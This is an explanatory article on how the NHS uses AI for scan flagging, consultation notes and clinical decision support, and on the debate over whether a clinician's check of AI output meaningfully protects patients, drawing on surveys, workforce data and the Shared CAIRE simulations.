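# AI in the NHS: radiology, consultation notes, clinical support and the clinician as overseer

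## Where the NHS uses AI and how the work was done before

The National Health Service (NHS) is the publicly funded health system of the United Kingdom. Its hospitals and general practices now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from many past examples to recognise patterns in images or produce text. Radiology departments use it to mark scans that may show disease. Doctors use it to write up their consultations, and other tools sort patients' requests, score their risk or advise on their care. Ministers and NHS bodies describe nearly all of this as support for clinicians, the doctors, nurses and other trained professionals who diagnose or treat patients. The clinician checks what the software produces and still makes the decision. The main dispute about AI in the NHS is how much protection that check gives. The answer depends a good deal on how the work is ordinarily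 done and at what point the software is used.

### Who runs the health service

NHS trusts provide most hospital care in England. They are public bodies that each run one or more hospitals, or ambulance, mental health or community services. Trusts' radiology departments belong to imaging networks, which are groups of neighbouring trusts that share scans and reporting staff and often buy software together. General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors patients usually see first, work in practices that are mostly independent businesses under contract to the NHS. Integrated care boards (ICBs) plan and pay for NHS services in their area.

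No single national body chooses the AI used in a patient's care. NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund*, the main national programme for AI on chest scans, allocated £21 million to 12 imaging networks covering 64 trusts. For software that writes consultation notes, NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* (2026) listed 30 suppliers on 8 October 2026, but each local organisation decides whether to use one and is responsible for assuring the software's safety.

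Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own health services. Scotland has health boards where England has trusts, and Northern Ireland's trusts provide social care as well as health care. A spending plan from ministers in London usually covers England alone, while surveys of doctors often span the whole UK. Guidance on AI also differs by nation, and the Royal College of General Practitioners' web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sorts it by nation and issuing body.

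Five bodies come up repeatedly. NHS England oversees the health service in England, distributes most of its money and issues national guidance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments and technologies are effective enough, and good enough value, for the NHS to use. The General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of the UK's doctors, sets their standards and can act against those who don't meet them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates patient safety concerns in England so that the health service can learn from them.

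The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), which had passed from the Commons to the Lords by mid-November 2026, would abolish NHS England. Most of its functions would go to the department, the Secretary of State and the ICBs, according to a law firm's summary, Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). In November 2025 ministers were aiming for March 2027, according to UK Parliament's *Transforming our health service* (2025). A news aggregator's item, HeadTopics' *Yvette Cooper Creates New Quango to Replace NHS England*, now gives the date as April 2027, after a missed target of October 2026, and says a new Special Health Authority would take in the staff first. The government still supports abolition. In *Improving accountability in NHS to win public trust*, a speech she gave as health minister on 26 November, Smyth (2026) defended it as a way to make clear who answers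 for the service. An earlier version of the Bill would also have moved HSSIB's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and practices, but ministers dropped the idea in October, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026).

### A chest X-ray, from request to report

Suppose a patient tells a GP about a cough that has lasted six weeks. The GP sends the local hospital a request for a chest X-ray, with the symptoms and the question the image should help answer. A radiographer, who operates the equipment, checks the request, takes the image and saves it to the hospital's digital archive. There it joins a worklist of scans waiting to be interpreted.

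Hospitals order that list mainly by urgency and time waited. Scans from the emergency department and the wards tend to go ahead of routine ones, as do scans of patients whose GP suspects cancer. Hospitals judge this urgency from the request. Unless the radiographer notices something alarming and tells someone, nobody has yet checked the image for disease, so a scan showing an unsuspected tumour can wait among the routine ones.

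A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in imaging, later opens the scan. For some kinds of scan, a reporting radiographer, who has further training in interpretation, reads it instead. The reader compares the image with any earlier ones and writes a radiology report on what the image shows, what that probably means and what should happen next. The report goes back to the GP. If the X-ray shows a worrying shadow, the patient usually has a CT scan, which shows the chest in much finer detail, and then further tests, because an X-ray alone cannot confirm or rule out cancer. In an emergency department, the doctor treating the patient often looks at the X-ray and acts before anyone has written a report.

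AI software analyses the scan after it is saved and before the reader opens it. The software returns an AI flag, which is a mark or score indicating that the scan may show a given abnormality. The hospital can use it to change the scan's place in the list, display the flag beside the image for the reader, or do both. A human still writes the report.

### A consultation, from conversation to record

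A GP appointment lasts about ten minutes. The GP asks questions, listens, perhaps examines the patient, and types a note into the electronic record during the conversation or just after it. The GP selects what to include in the note, which covers the symptoms that matter, some relevant symptoms the patient does not have, the findings, the GP's opinion and the plan. The next clinician who sees the patient will rely on it. The GP may also need to write a prescription or a referral letter, and some of that writing continues into the evening.

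In hospital clinics, the doctor traditionally dictates a letter to the GP, a secretary types it, and the doctor checks and signs it. Parts of the hospital record are not digital. BMJ Group's *A paper-free NHS remains a distant reality, suggests BMJ analysis* (August 2026) reported that four fifths of trusts still used pen and paper for record keeping.

The clinician starts an AI scribe at the beginning of this process by switching on a microphone. The software, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology (AVT), records the conversation, transcribes it and drafts the note. The clinician is then supposed to read, correct and file the note. Shand and Morris (2026), in *Ambient voice technology in health care*, found that products vary widely. Some only write notes, while others also produce letters, referrals or summaries for the patient. Some are built into the electronic record, while others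 run alongside it. In one NHS trial, described in Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits*, the same product worked in hospitals, GP practices and mental health services.

A radiologist can check an AI flag against the image the software analysed. A GP reviewing an AI-drafted note was present at the consultation, but may have only memory to check the note against unless the product keeps the transcript or recording.

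### How widely the NHS uses each kind of tool

The NHS uses three kinds of AI tool: software that flags scans, software that drafts notes, and clinical decision support, which gives a clinician a risk score, a ranking or advice about a particular patient. The figures for scan-flagging software are the most reliable.

The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR), the specialty's professional body, surveys the clinical directors of radiology departments each year and published its 2025 results on 18 June 2026 (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026). Three-quarters of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, according to *More work than relief*, an account of the survey on the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. The most common use was to help identify features of interest on scans, in 58% of departments, while only 11% used AI to draft reports. *Curb your enthusiasm* (Dodsworth and Lawrence,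 2025) reports that 54% of NHS trusts used AI in radiology in 2023. Trusts and departments are different units, so the figures show a rise since 2023 but not its exact size. The percentages also don't show how many scans the software reads, because a department with one tool for one kind of scan counts the same as a department with ten tools.

Reading chest X-rays is the largest single AI programme. England performs more than seven million of these X-rays a year, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) stated in June that AI for reading them was available in half of England's trusts and would be in every trust by 2029. Cancer centres also use image software to outline tumours and healthy organs before radiotherapy. Digital Health's *AI underused where it could deliver productivity gains, says RCR* (2026) reports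 RCR figures showing that 81% of UK centres did so in 2025, with clinicians reviewing the outlines.

AI scribes seem to have spread faster. In August 2025, *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs through a doctors' website and found that 14% used a scribe and another 39% intended to adopt one soon. A later study, publicised by the London hospital charity Barts Charity, found that four in ten GPs currently used one and a further 23% had done so before. Current users switched it on in an average of 60% of their consultations. If they see about as many patients as their colleagues, a rough estimate is that scribes are used in a quarter of GP consultations. Comparing two separate surveys of volunteers may overstate or understate the growth in use. The figures exclude hospitals, where scribes are used in outpatient clinics and emergency departments.

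Clinical decision support is much harder to count, partly because the label covers everything from stroke software that advises on a brain scan to a chatbot that a doctor consults about a rash. Related tools sort patients before a clinician sees them. NHS England is adding one to the NHS App to direct people to a suitable service, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. The nearest thing to a national figure comes from the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, which is based on answers from 2,108 practising GPs and also counts scribes and general chatbots as AI. The survey ran in July and August 2025, and fewer than one in twenty of the people invited took part, according to the College's *RCGP GP Voice Survey 2025 Findings Report*. *How are GPs using AI?*, a study of the same answers by the Nuffield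 Trust, a health think tank, separates GPs whose practice had chosen the tool from those who had obtained one themselves. The second group is hard to include in a national count, because a trust or practice cannot list software that it did not buy.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test such as an AI flag performs. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. A false positive is a flag on a healthy case, and a false negative is a diseased case without a flag.

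An invented example shows how the numbers combine. Take 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a lung cancer, and software with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. (The figures are illustrative and describe no actual product.)

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 990 | 1,075 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 8,910 | 8,925 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software finds 85 of the 100 cancers and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 healthy scans, or 10%. So only 85 of its 1,075 flags, about 8%, point to a cancer. This share is low, even though both headline percentages sound high, because healthy scans outnumber cancers by 99 to 1.

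The 8% depends as much on how common cancer is among the patients as on the software. If a hospital used the same product on 10,000 patients of whom 500 had cancer, perhaps because their GPs already suspected it, the software would produce 425 true flags and 950 false ones, so about 31% of flags would be right. A hospital can also adjust the score at which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more cancers but flags more healthy people, a trade-off that Dodsworth and Lawrence describe as inherent in diagnostic tests. They point out that extra false positives may cause patients needless worry and increase demand for follow-up tests.

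### Four roles for the same software

The consequences of a wrong or missing flag depend on what the hospital uses the software for. One product can have several uses.

AI's most limited role is to reorder the queue of scans, which the NHS calls prioritisation. A human still reads all 10,000 scans in the example, but reads the 1,075 flagged ones first. The flagged scans include 85 of the 100 cancers, so those patients get an earlier report. Patients with the other 15 cancers wait behind the flagged scans, most of which show no cancer, and may wait longer than they would have without AI. Where a department reads every scan on the day it arrives, the new order changes very little.

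Software used as a second reader assesses an image that a human also interprets. The health department's phrase for its chest X-ray tools, a "second pair of eyes", describes this role. The flag is meant to draw attention to a cancer that the human would have overlooked, but the reader also has to consider and dismiss 990 false flags. The timing of the flag also matters, because a radiologist who sees it before looking at the image no longer forms a fully separate opinion.

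For some tasks, AI produces a first draft that the clinician edits and approves. AI scribes draft consultation notes, radiotherapy tools draft outlines of tumours, and a minority of radiology departments also have AI draft the report. The clinician has to notice both errors and omissions in a draft that looks finished.

A sole decider settles the case without a clinician reviewing it, which is also called autonomous use. A hospital might let the software issue a normal result for every unflagged scan. In the example, its readers would have 8,925 fewer of the 10,000 scans to read, but 15 people with cancer would receive an all-clear that no human had checked. Human readers miss cancers too, so judging this use fairly requires knowing how many of those 15 a radiologist would have found.

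## The NHS case for AI that supports clinicians

Ministers have ruled out letting software make a diagnosis alone. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care announced £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI across England, and Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, promised to do this "with clinicians firmly in control". In *AI will never replace doctors*, an article for the radio station LBC, Murray wrote, "Trained clinicians will still make every diagnostic decision."

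That promise doesn't specify which clinician decides. In Murray's example from Bradford, the software helps doctors pick out urgent X-rays overnight, when staff might otherwise wait for a formal report. At that hour, the clinician in control may be an emergency doctor who has the software's flag but no radiologist's opinion.

Senior doctors take a similar view. Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, was deputy chair of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025 to advise on new rules. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), she said patients want to know when the NHS is using AI, "that it supports rather than replaces clinicians" and that accountability is clear if something goes wrong. In *AI rollout in NHS to increase*, Quinn quotes Stephen Harden, president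 of the RCR, as saying that AI should not replace "the expert judgment that patients value and expect".

The government's 10 Year Health Plan for England (2025) only partly fits this position. In it, ministers commit the NHS to more use of ambient voice technology and the NHS App, and to a single patient record, according to the Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). Clinicians would use the voice technology and the shared record themselves. But ministers also propose that the App should give AI-generated advice on non-urgent problems directly to patients, a feature nicknamed the "doctor in your pocket". A patient who reads that a cough can wait may well stay at home, although ministers could reply that advice is not a diagnosis.

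Ministers also expect AI to save money. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in October as part of a wider attempt to cut government spending. The stated aim is "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin".

People who argue that AI should support clinicians give several reasons, some of which justify having a clinician check every case much better than others do.

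### A scan needs the patient's history

A pale patch on a chest X-ray may be an infection, an old scar or a tumour. If an X-ray from five years ago shows the same patch at the same size, it is probably a scar. If the patient has had a fever for three days, infection becomes more likely. A radiologist can weigh this evidence, which is not available to software that analyses a single image. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors. In England they spend an average of 17% of their time preparing for meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*.

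This is a good reason to leave the interpretation to a person, provided that the history reaches that person. A request may contain only a line or two about the patient, and the earlier images may be at another hospital. The software's limitation may also be temporary, because developers can design software that takes in earlier scans and notes, and a single patient record would make both easier to supply. The argument is strongest when the tool analyses one image in isolation and the question depends heavily on the patient's past. It is weaker for a question such as whether a wrist is broken.

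### Software can fail in ways that testing missed

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge who chaired the National Commission's technology group, argues that generative AI (the kind that produces text, as scribes do) can behave differently in different circumstances and can change after its release. A single approval therefore cannot settle whether it is safe. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, says his company has seen performance change once systems are in routine use. The company monitors AI for NHS hospitals, so it has direct experience of the problem and a commercial interest in it. Neither man gave figures in his comments, which the MHRA published.

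A clinician who checks each case may catch a wrong flag before it harms that patient, but will find it much harder to notice that the software itself has got worse. In the invented example of 10,000 chest X-rays, the software flagged 85 of 100 cancers. If an update reduced that number to 80, five more patients would go unflagged, and their scans would be spread among the department's many readers. Each reader might even find the cancer without suspecting that the software had changed. The risk of hidden failure is therefore a reason for clinicians to check each case, but their checks are not enough. To discover the decline, someone also has to collect results from the whole department and compare them over time. The Commission recommended continuous monitoring of this kind, and Harden welcomed it.

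Checking also takes time. One radiologist who answered the RCR's census wrote that AI helps with some aspects of stroke imaging but slows down reporting, because the radiologist has to check its output, often decides it is wrong and must then explain this in the report. This is only one anonymous comment, but it describes the checking that ministers promise clinicians will do.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

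When a doctor misses a cancer, the patient knows whom to complain about, and the General Medical Council can act against that doctor, but it has no such power over software. If a clinician makes the final decision, the existing system of accountability can continue.

The public only partly shares this view of responsibility. For King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), the polling company Focaldata asked 2,093 UK adults whom they would hold most responsible if staff were using AI on scans and a problem was missed. The largest group, 34%, chose the professional using the AI. Another 24% chose the trust or hospital that had introduced it, 20% said responsibility would be shared, 10% chose the regulators and 6% chose the developer.

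In a June 2025 survey of Royal College of Physicians members, 54% raised concerns about liability and 73% named the risk of error as their biggest concern, according to the College's *RCP engagement on AI regulation and the future of digital healthcare*. The College's statement gives no sample size, so the percentages show that some doctors have these concerns but are a poor measure of how many do.

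Accountability requires a person or an organisation with the authority to decide and the duty to answer for the result. It does not require that person to make the diagnosis more accurate. A trust or a manufacturer could in principle take on the duty, as two in five of the people in the King's poll seemed to think one of them, or a regulator, already should. (The rules that apply now are a separate matter.)

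### Too few radiologists

Every radiology department in the UK responded to the Royal College of Radiologists' census. The College estimates that in 2025 the UK had 32% fewer consultant radiologists, the senior doctors of the specialty, than it needed for safe and effective care, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts. Its estimate for 2024 was 29%, but it has refined its method over the years and warns that comparisons are difficult. It expects the gap to reach 40% by 2030 if nothing changes.

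The Royal College of Radiologists' *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England* reports a 33% shortfall of radiologists in England and forecasts a 41% shortfall for 2030. The current shortfall ranges from 22% in London to 43% in the North East. Demand for complex scans such as CT and MRI grew by 9% in England in the latest year, while the number of consultants grew by 4.2%. Yet 38% of UK radiology departments had a recruitment freeze at some point in 2025, twice the share in 2024.

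Hospitals fill part of the gap by sending scans to private companies, hiring temporary doctors and paying their own staff overtime. This cost £362 million across the UK, enough, the College calculates, to pay more than 3,000 consultants. Nearly one million scan results still took longer than a month to arrive last year, according to Harden in *We spend millions on NHS outsourcing*. Four in five clinical directors knew of patients whose condition had worsened because staff shortages caused delays.

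The RCR represents radiologists and campaigns for more training places, and the size of the shortfall depends on its own estimate of how many doctors the country needs. The growth in scanning and the spending on stopgaps are also signs of a shortage, and neither depends on that estimate.

The Royal College of Radiologists sees AI as a help to doctors, not a substitute for them. "AI does not mean we need fewer doctors," Harden said when the College published its findings on AI. *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the College's response to a trial of AI in breast screening, warned that such a tool would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The College went further in a submission on the NHS workforce, writing that AI "will never be able to replace the expertise and skill of our members", according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR issues response to 10-year NHS workforce plan*. This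 is a prediction that no survey of present-day departments can support.

There is better evidence for the narrower claim that AI has not yet reduced the need for radiologists. In departments that use AI to help interpret images, 13% of clinical directors said it had reduced the workload, 15% said it had increased it and nearly three-quarters saw no effect. Slightly more reported a reduction from AI used for prioritisation (23%) and from AI that drafts reports (24%), though few departments have the latter. In Northern Ireland, every hospital uses AI in some form, and no clinical director reported any effect on radiologists' workload.

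These figures are directors' impressions of a single year, and some departments had only just installed their software. They also measure something different from the figures behind the government's claim that AI has cut the time to analyse scans from eight days to four. Quinn says that claim comes from 25 trusts. A patient can get an urgent result sooner because the scan has moved up the list, even though the radiologist still has the same number to read.

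This makes it harder to use the shortage as an argument for AI that supports clinicians. If radiologists must still interpret every scan, AI may help them find more disease or reach urgent patients earlier, but it won't free much of their time. It may even take up more of it, because they must also consider the AI's findings. The College proposes spending more on AI for administration, which it says the NHS underuses. That would save time without affecting diagnosis. It is uncertain how much time, since only 13% of departments use AI for staff rotas and 12% for referrals and appointments, and most directors who have tried AI for appointments saw no change in workload.

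### What patients and staff say they want

The Health Foundation, a health charity and research body, ran the largest of the recent UK surveys. It questioned 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff between July and October 2025. The public sample was chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Nearly all respondents answered online, but 240 members of the public at risk of digital exclusion answered by telephone.

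Among the public, 54% supported the use of AI in patient care, such as diagnosing illness and recommending treatment, and 33% did not. Among staff, 80% supported it. Half of staff agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, compared with 24% of the public. The staff sample included administrators and healthcare assistants, so these are not the views of doctors alone. Still, the results are slightly awkward for the case for AI that supports clinicians, which relies on staff to question the software's output, because staff seem readier than the public to believe it.

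To test how much a human check matters, the researchers described six uses of AI to the public, telling half the sample that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that nobody was meant to check them. Support was markedly lower in the second group, especially for diagnosis and treatment. Even with a check, 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% would not. This is stronger evidence than answers to a direct question about oversight, because each person saw only one version and had no reason to exaggerate the difference.

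The Health Foundation also asked people to choose between pairs of aims. They preferred a human check of AI outputs to the fastest possible test results by 70% to 30%. The question did not specify how long the check would take or how many errors it would prevent, so the answers show a general priority but not how much delay people would accept. People were much more evenly divided about health advice, with 55% saying it was more important to always get it from a person and 45% to get it as quickly as possible.

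In March and April 2026, the research company Ipsos ran deliberative workshops for the Health Foundation with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The workshops gave people time to discuss the subject before settling on a view, whereas a survey collects first reactions. Participants put accuracy first, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting. They saw human oversight as an important safeguard, particularly in diagnosis, and wanted some oversight even for low-risk administrative uses. Speed mattered to them only once accuracy and oversight were secure. Seventy-eight people cannot represent the country statistically, but their answers agree with the polling. *The public's views on the regulation of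 AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the workshops and the polling, and concludes that most support for AI in health care depends on both accuracy and human oversight.

The King's poll, conducted online in the last week of March 2026, found the public more divided. Asked about AI that helps professionals with clinical decisions, 37% were in favour and 38% against. King's offered a neutral answer, which 23% chose, so the wording may explain part of the difference from the Health Foundation's 54%. King's also describes its weighting inconsistently, naming past vote in one place and education in another. Respondents' typical guess was that 39% of GPs used AI in clinical decisions, while 8% of GPs said they did.

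King's then asked respondents what should happen if an NHS-approved AI system disagreed with their doctor's diagnosis. Most (55%) wanted a second doctor to review the case before anyone made a decision. Another 26% would leave the decision to their own doctor, and 9% wanted to hear about the disagreement and decide for themselves. Only 7% would follow the AI, even though King's stated in that option that evidence had shown the AI to be more accurate than doctors in such cases.

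People's trust in a doctor also depends on the doctor's condition. King's asked half the sample whether they would trust an AI system or "a doctor" more to get the right outcome, and asked the other half to compare the AI with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift".

| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust a tired doctor more | Trust AI more than a doctor | Trust AI more than a tired doctor |
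|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological therapy | 78% | 55% | 5% | 12% |
| Order of treatment in A&E | 65% | 50% | 10% | 16% |
| Predicting stroke risk | 58% | 45% | 13% | 18% |
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% | 17% | 24% |

People still trust the tired doctor more than the AI on every task, but by a much smaller margin. On stroke risk, the doctor's lead falls from 45 percentage points to 27. Most of the people who lost confidence in the doctor did not come to favour the AI, and presumably trusted both equally or were unsure. The workshop participants had also compared AI with a clinician who had enough time, which a department lacking a third of the consultants it needs may often be unable to provide.

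### When the reasons conflict

If a good trial found that a radiologist's check made no difference to accuracy for one kind of scan, the argument that radiologists should check it because they know the patient's history would mostly fail, since whatever they knew had not improved the results. The software could still fail unexpectedly under conditions the trial had not tested, but monitoring might deal with that better than a second look at every image. The shortage of radiologists would then be a reason to drop the check and spend the time on patients.

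Accountability and public trust would still be reasons to have a clinician check the AI's output. Somebody would have to answer for mistakes, and the obvious person would be a clinician who had seen the case. Many patients would also want a clinician involved. In a King's College London survey, 36% of people said they would never be comfortable with AI making decisions about their care without review. The share was 47% among those aged 65 and over and 21% among those aged 18 to 24, although the youngest group was the most opposed to clinical AI in general.

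Some of this preference has little to do with error. In an earlier survey by the Health Foundation, 53% of the public expected AI to make them feel more distant from healthcare staff, and 65% of staff expected to feel more distant from patients. A person could reasonably want a doctor involved for that reason alone. But a radiologist who checks a scan without ever meeting the patient does little to reduce that distance.

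Other people probably want the check because they believe it prevents mistakes. In the King's poll, 23% would accept unreviewed decisions once AI had proved as accurate as professionals, and 23% once it had proved more accurate (people could choose more than one answer). The workshop participants ranked accuracy above everything else. If the check did not improve accuracy, it would not give these people the protection they expect. Telling them that a clinician was in control might keep their trust for a while. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that people will gain lasting confidence by finding that these systems improve their care, not through publicity about safety.

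## The case that a clinician's oversight is weaker than it sounds

Most critics of the NHS position agree that a clinician should make the decision. They doubt that a clinician who checks AI output is really making it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The NHS names a clinician as the check on the software, and the software seems safe partly because that person is there.
2. The clinician has little time, many other patients and no view of how the software reached its output. Seeing the output also affects the clinician's own judgement.
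3. The clinician therefore accepts most outputs without much scrutiny, and the check becomes a formality.
4. When a wrong output harms a patient, the clinician who approved it takes the blame.

If all four are true, the arrangement protects patients less well than it protects the companies that make the software and the hospitals that buy it. The argument applies even to conscientious doctors, because a careful doctor with forty results to approve before lunch faces the same pressures. But the second and third steps are claims about how people behave, so they need evidence. The most direct tests are experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better judgement.

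Neil Lawrence's AI programme at Cambridge, ai@cam, made a similar argument on 10 September 2026 in *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. It warned that a person can remain "nominally responsible" for a decision that the system has in practice already shaped or settled. For example, a radiologist who opens scans in the order set by the software is responsible for every report but has not decided which patients wait. The programme expects the problem to grow with agentic AI, which takes actions as well as giving advice, and it wants rules on which actions AI may take. It supports AI in the NHS, and its warning is general, without measurements from hospitals.

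### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Tom Lawton, a critical care consultant who heads clinical AI at Bradford's hospitals, has developed the point about blame furthest. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) compares the clinician to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip. A clinician who becomes a liability sink draws blame away from the people who designed, bought and approved a system, despite having had little control over it.

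The main example is software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. It works from coded data in the electronic record, and the clinician either accepts the recommendation or replaces it. The clinician may know that the patient dreads injections, but may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups. Forming an opinion before looking at the output does not help much, because if the two differ, the clinician must still choose between a recommendation that nobody can fully explain and a judgement that now seems less certain.

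The paper compares the clinician to the driver of a Tesla. In many collisions Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact, yet in the UK the driver would probably be liable. The comparison is loose, because a clinician usually has more than a second and can ask a colleague, but it does show that oversight achieves little when the overseer has no fair chance to intervene.

Blame tends to stay with the clinician because a patient can prove a doctor's mistake more easily than a defect in complex software. *Accidental injustice*, an article on the law in England and Wales, also predicts that courts will hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects. The employer often pays the damages, but only after the clinician is found to be at fault. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress after harming a patient, and that understanding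 the mistake helps some recover. If nobody can explain the software's error, clinicians may learn only to distrust the software.

Software companies also have a commercial reason to keep a clinician in the process. According to the same paper, a product sold as support for clinicians reaches the market faster and more cheaply than one sold as making the diagnosis. The clinician's presence is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested whether the clinician's oversight works.

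Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) raises the reasonable objection that if a system's safety depends on a person who can override it, that person should answer for doing the job negligently. It also raises the opposing concern that practitioners may be unable to tell why a system gave a particular answer. The two points apply to different mistakes. A radiologist who overlooks an obvious tumour because the software did not flag it could have found it by looking, but a doctor who relies on a risk score distorted by poor training data may have had no means of noticing. The liability sink argument is much stronger in the second case.

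### The Shared CAIRE simulations

Lawton and researchers at the University of York then studied how clinicians respond to different kinds of AI advice. The MPS Foundation funded their project, Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation). The foundation belongs to the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing negligence claims and so has an interest in where blame falls. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports the results.

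Twenty-one NHS clinicians each held three mock consultations with actors playing the patients. Those in diabetes care had to decide whether a patient should start insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its output beforehand, which let them choose when it would be wrong. In each specialty, the AI's advice matched clinical guidance in one scenario and contradicted it in another. In a third, the right course was unclear and the AI offered only one of the options.

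The team compared five roles for AI with an ordinary consultation:

| Role | What the software provides | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Talks to the patient and decides |
| Recommendation | A recommended treatment | Talks to the patient, then accepts or replaces it |
| Information | Risks and relevant facts, with no recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |
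| Information and recommendation | Both | Talks to the patient and decides |
| Chatbot with sign-off | A decision already agreed with the patient | Signs it off or calls the patient in |
| Chatbot before the consultation | A transcript, background and a recommendation | Talks to the patient and decides |

Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. Several liked having exact risks to show the patient. They objected to recommendations that made a difficult choice look simple or ignored the patient's wishes, such as those of a woman traumatised by an earlier birth.

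Some clinicians also began to doubt themselves. In one obstetric scenario, the software recommended a vaginal birth for a woman with a vertical scar from an earlier birth at 26 weeks, although such a scar is a well-established reason to avoid one. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," one clinician said. Another rejected the same advice and chose not to tell the patient about it.

The influence was not always harmful. A diabetes doctor felt pressure to start insulin and said that without the AI they would probably have continued with lifestyle changes. Lawton and colleagues present this as a worrying case of deference, but by their own description of the scenario, the software's advice agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have moved the doctor towards the better treatment. A useful tool has to change some decisions, and a clinician may feel much the same whether the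 change is for better or worse.

Every clinician expected to be liable if a patient came to harm. The actors also named the clinician most often, ahead of the patient and the AI. When independent clinicians read the transcripts and said where responsibility would lie, they chose the clinician alone in 30 of 67 answers. In some of the others, they chose the trust or said it would depend on the harm. The study's evidence from the patients' side is limited to 13 actors and a five-member public panel. One panel member said that if a machine contradicted the doctor, "I'm going to lose confidence all round."

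The researchers developed the idea of "algorithmic deference" from the interviews. It differs from automation bias, which means trusting the software too much, because a clinician may think the software is wrong and follow it anyway, perhaps because rejecting it would be harder to defend later. The white paper cites research in which jurors thought it more reasonable for doctors to accept AI advice than to reject it, although judges decide medical negligence claims in England. The paper also cites an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, in which 54% felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with. The simulations revealed more unease than that figure suggests, but an uneasy doctor may still make the right decision.

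The white paper does not report how often clinicians followed wrong advice. Among the reviewers, 73% agreed with the outcome of the consultations, but the paper does not separate the scenarios in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. Every clinician who could have signed off the chatbot's decision asked to see the patient instead, which goes against the critics, because the check did not become a formality in that setting. But these clinicians had three patients in two hours and knew that researchers were watching, so the result might be different at the end of a full clinic.

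### Information instead of a recommendation

The white paper's main proposal is that AI should give clinicians information and leave the recommendation to them, at least until the law makes it easier to hold software companies liable. A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation and turns out to be wrong has to explain the rejection. If the AI only lists risks, the doctor must still justify the decision, but doesn't have to explain why they rejected a recommendation.

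The researchers also want companies to explain what data they trained the software on and where it is likely to fail. They say hospitals should give staff protected time to learn this and tell them plainly that they need not defer to the output. If a hospital does buy software that makes recommendations, the researchers advise it to consider a contract under which the company shares the cost of any harm.

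Information and recommendations are hard to separate. If a hospital sends every patient with a flagged X-ray for a CT scan, the flag works as a recommendation whatever its label, and the white paper warns hospitals about such arrangements. Information alone can also make clinicians doubt themselves. One of the paper's strongest accounts of self-doubt, from a doctor who felt "a bit guilty" for disagreeing with the output, comes from a consultation listed under the information-only role.

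Some evidence also supports recommendations. A randomised trial in Kenya, with more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, tested a tool that suggested diagnoses and treatments during consultations. The tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). In the University of Birmingham's account of the trial, Alastair Denniston, who chaired the National Commission, said the tool had not undermined clinicians' autonomy. Kenyan primary care is very different from an NHS clinic, but the trial weakens the argument that recommendations are a mistake in general.

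### The separate claim that AI adds work

Other sceptics worry more about the clinician's workload. Trust the Evidence's *The Government’s Obsession with Artificial Intelligence and Tech*, a newsletter article, calls AI "an unreliable assistant whose mistakes the clinician owns". The article argues that radiologists must still read the whole image and reach their own conclusion, because they may have to defend their reports in court. They also have to dismiss the software's false alarms. At 30 seconds each, the 990 in the invented chest X-ray example would take just over eight hours.

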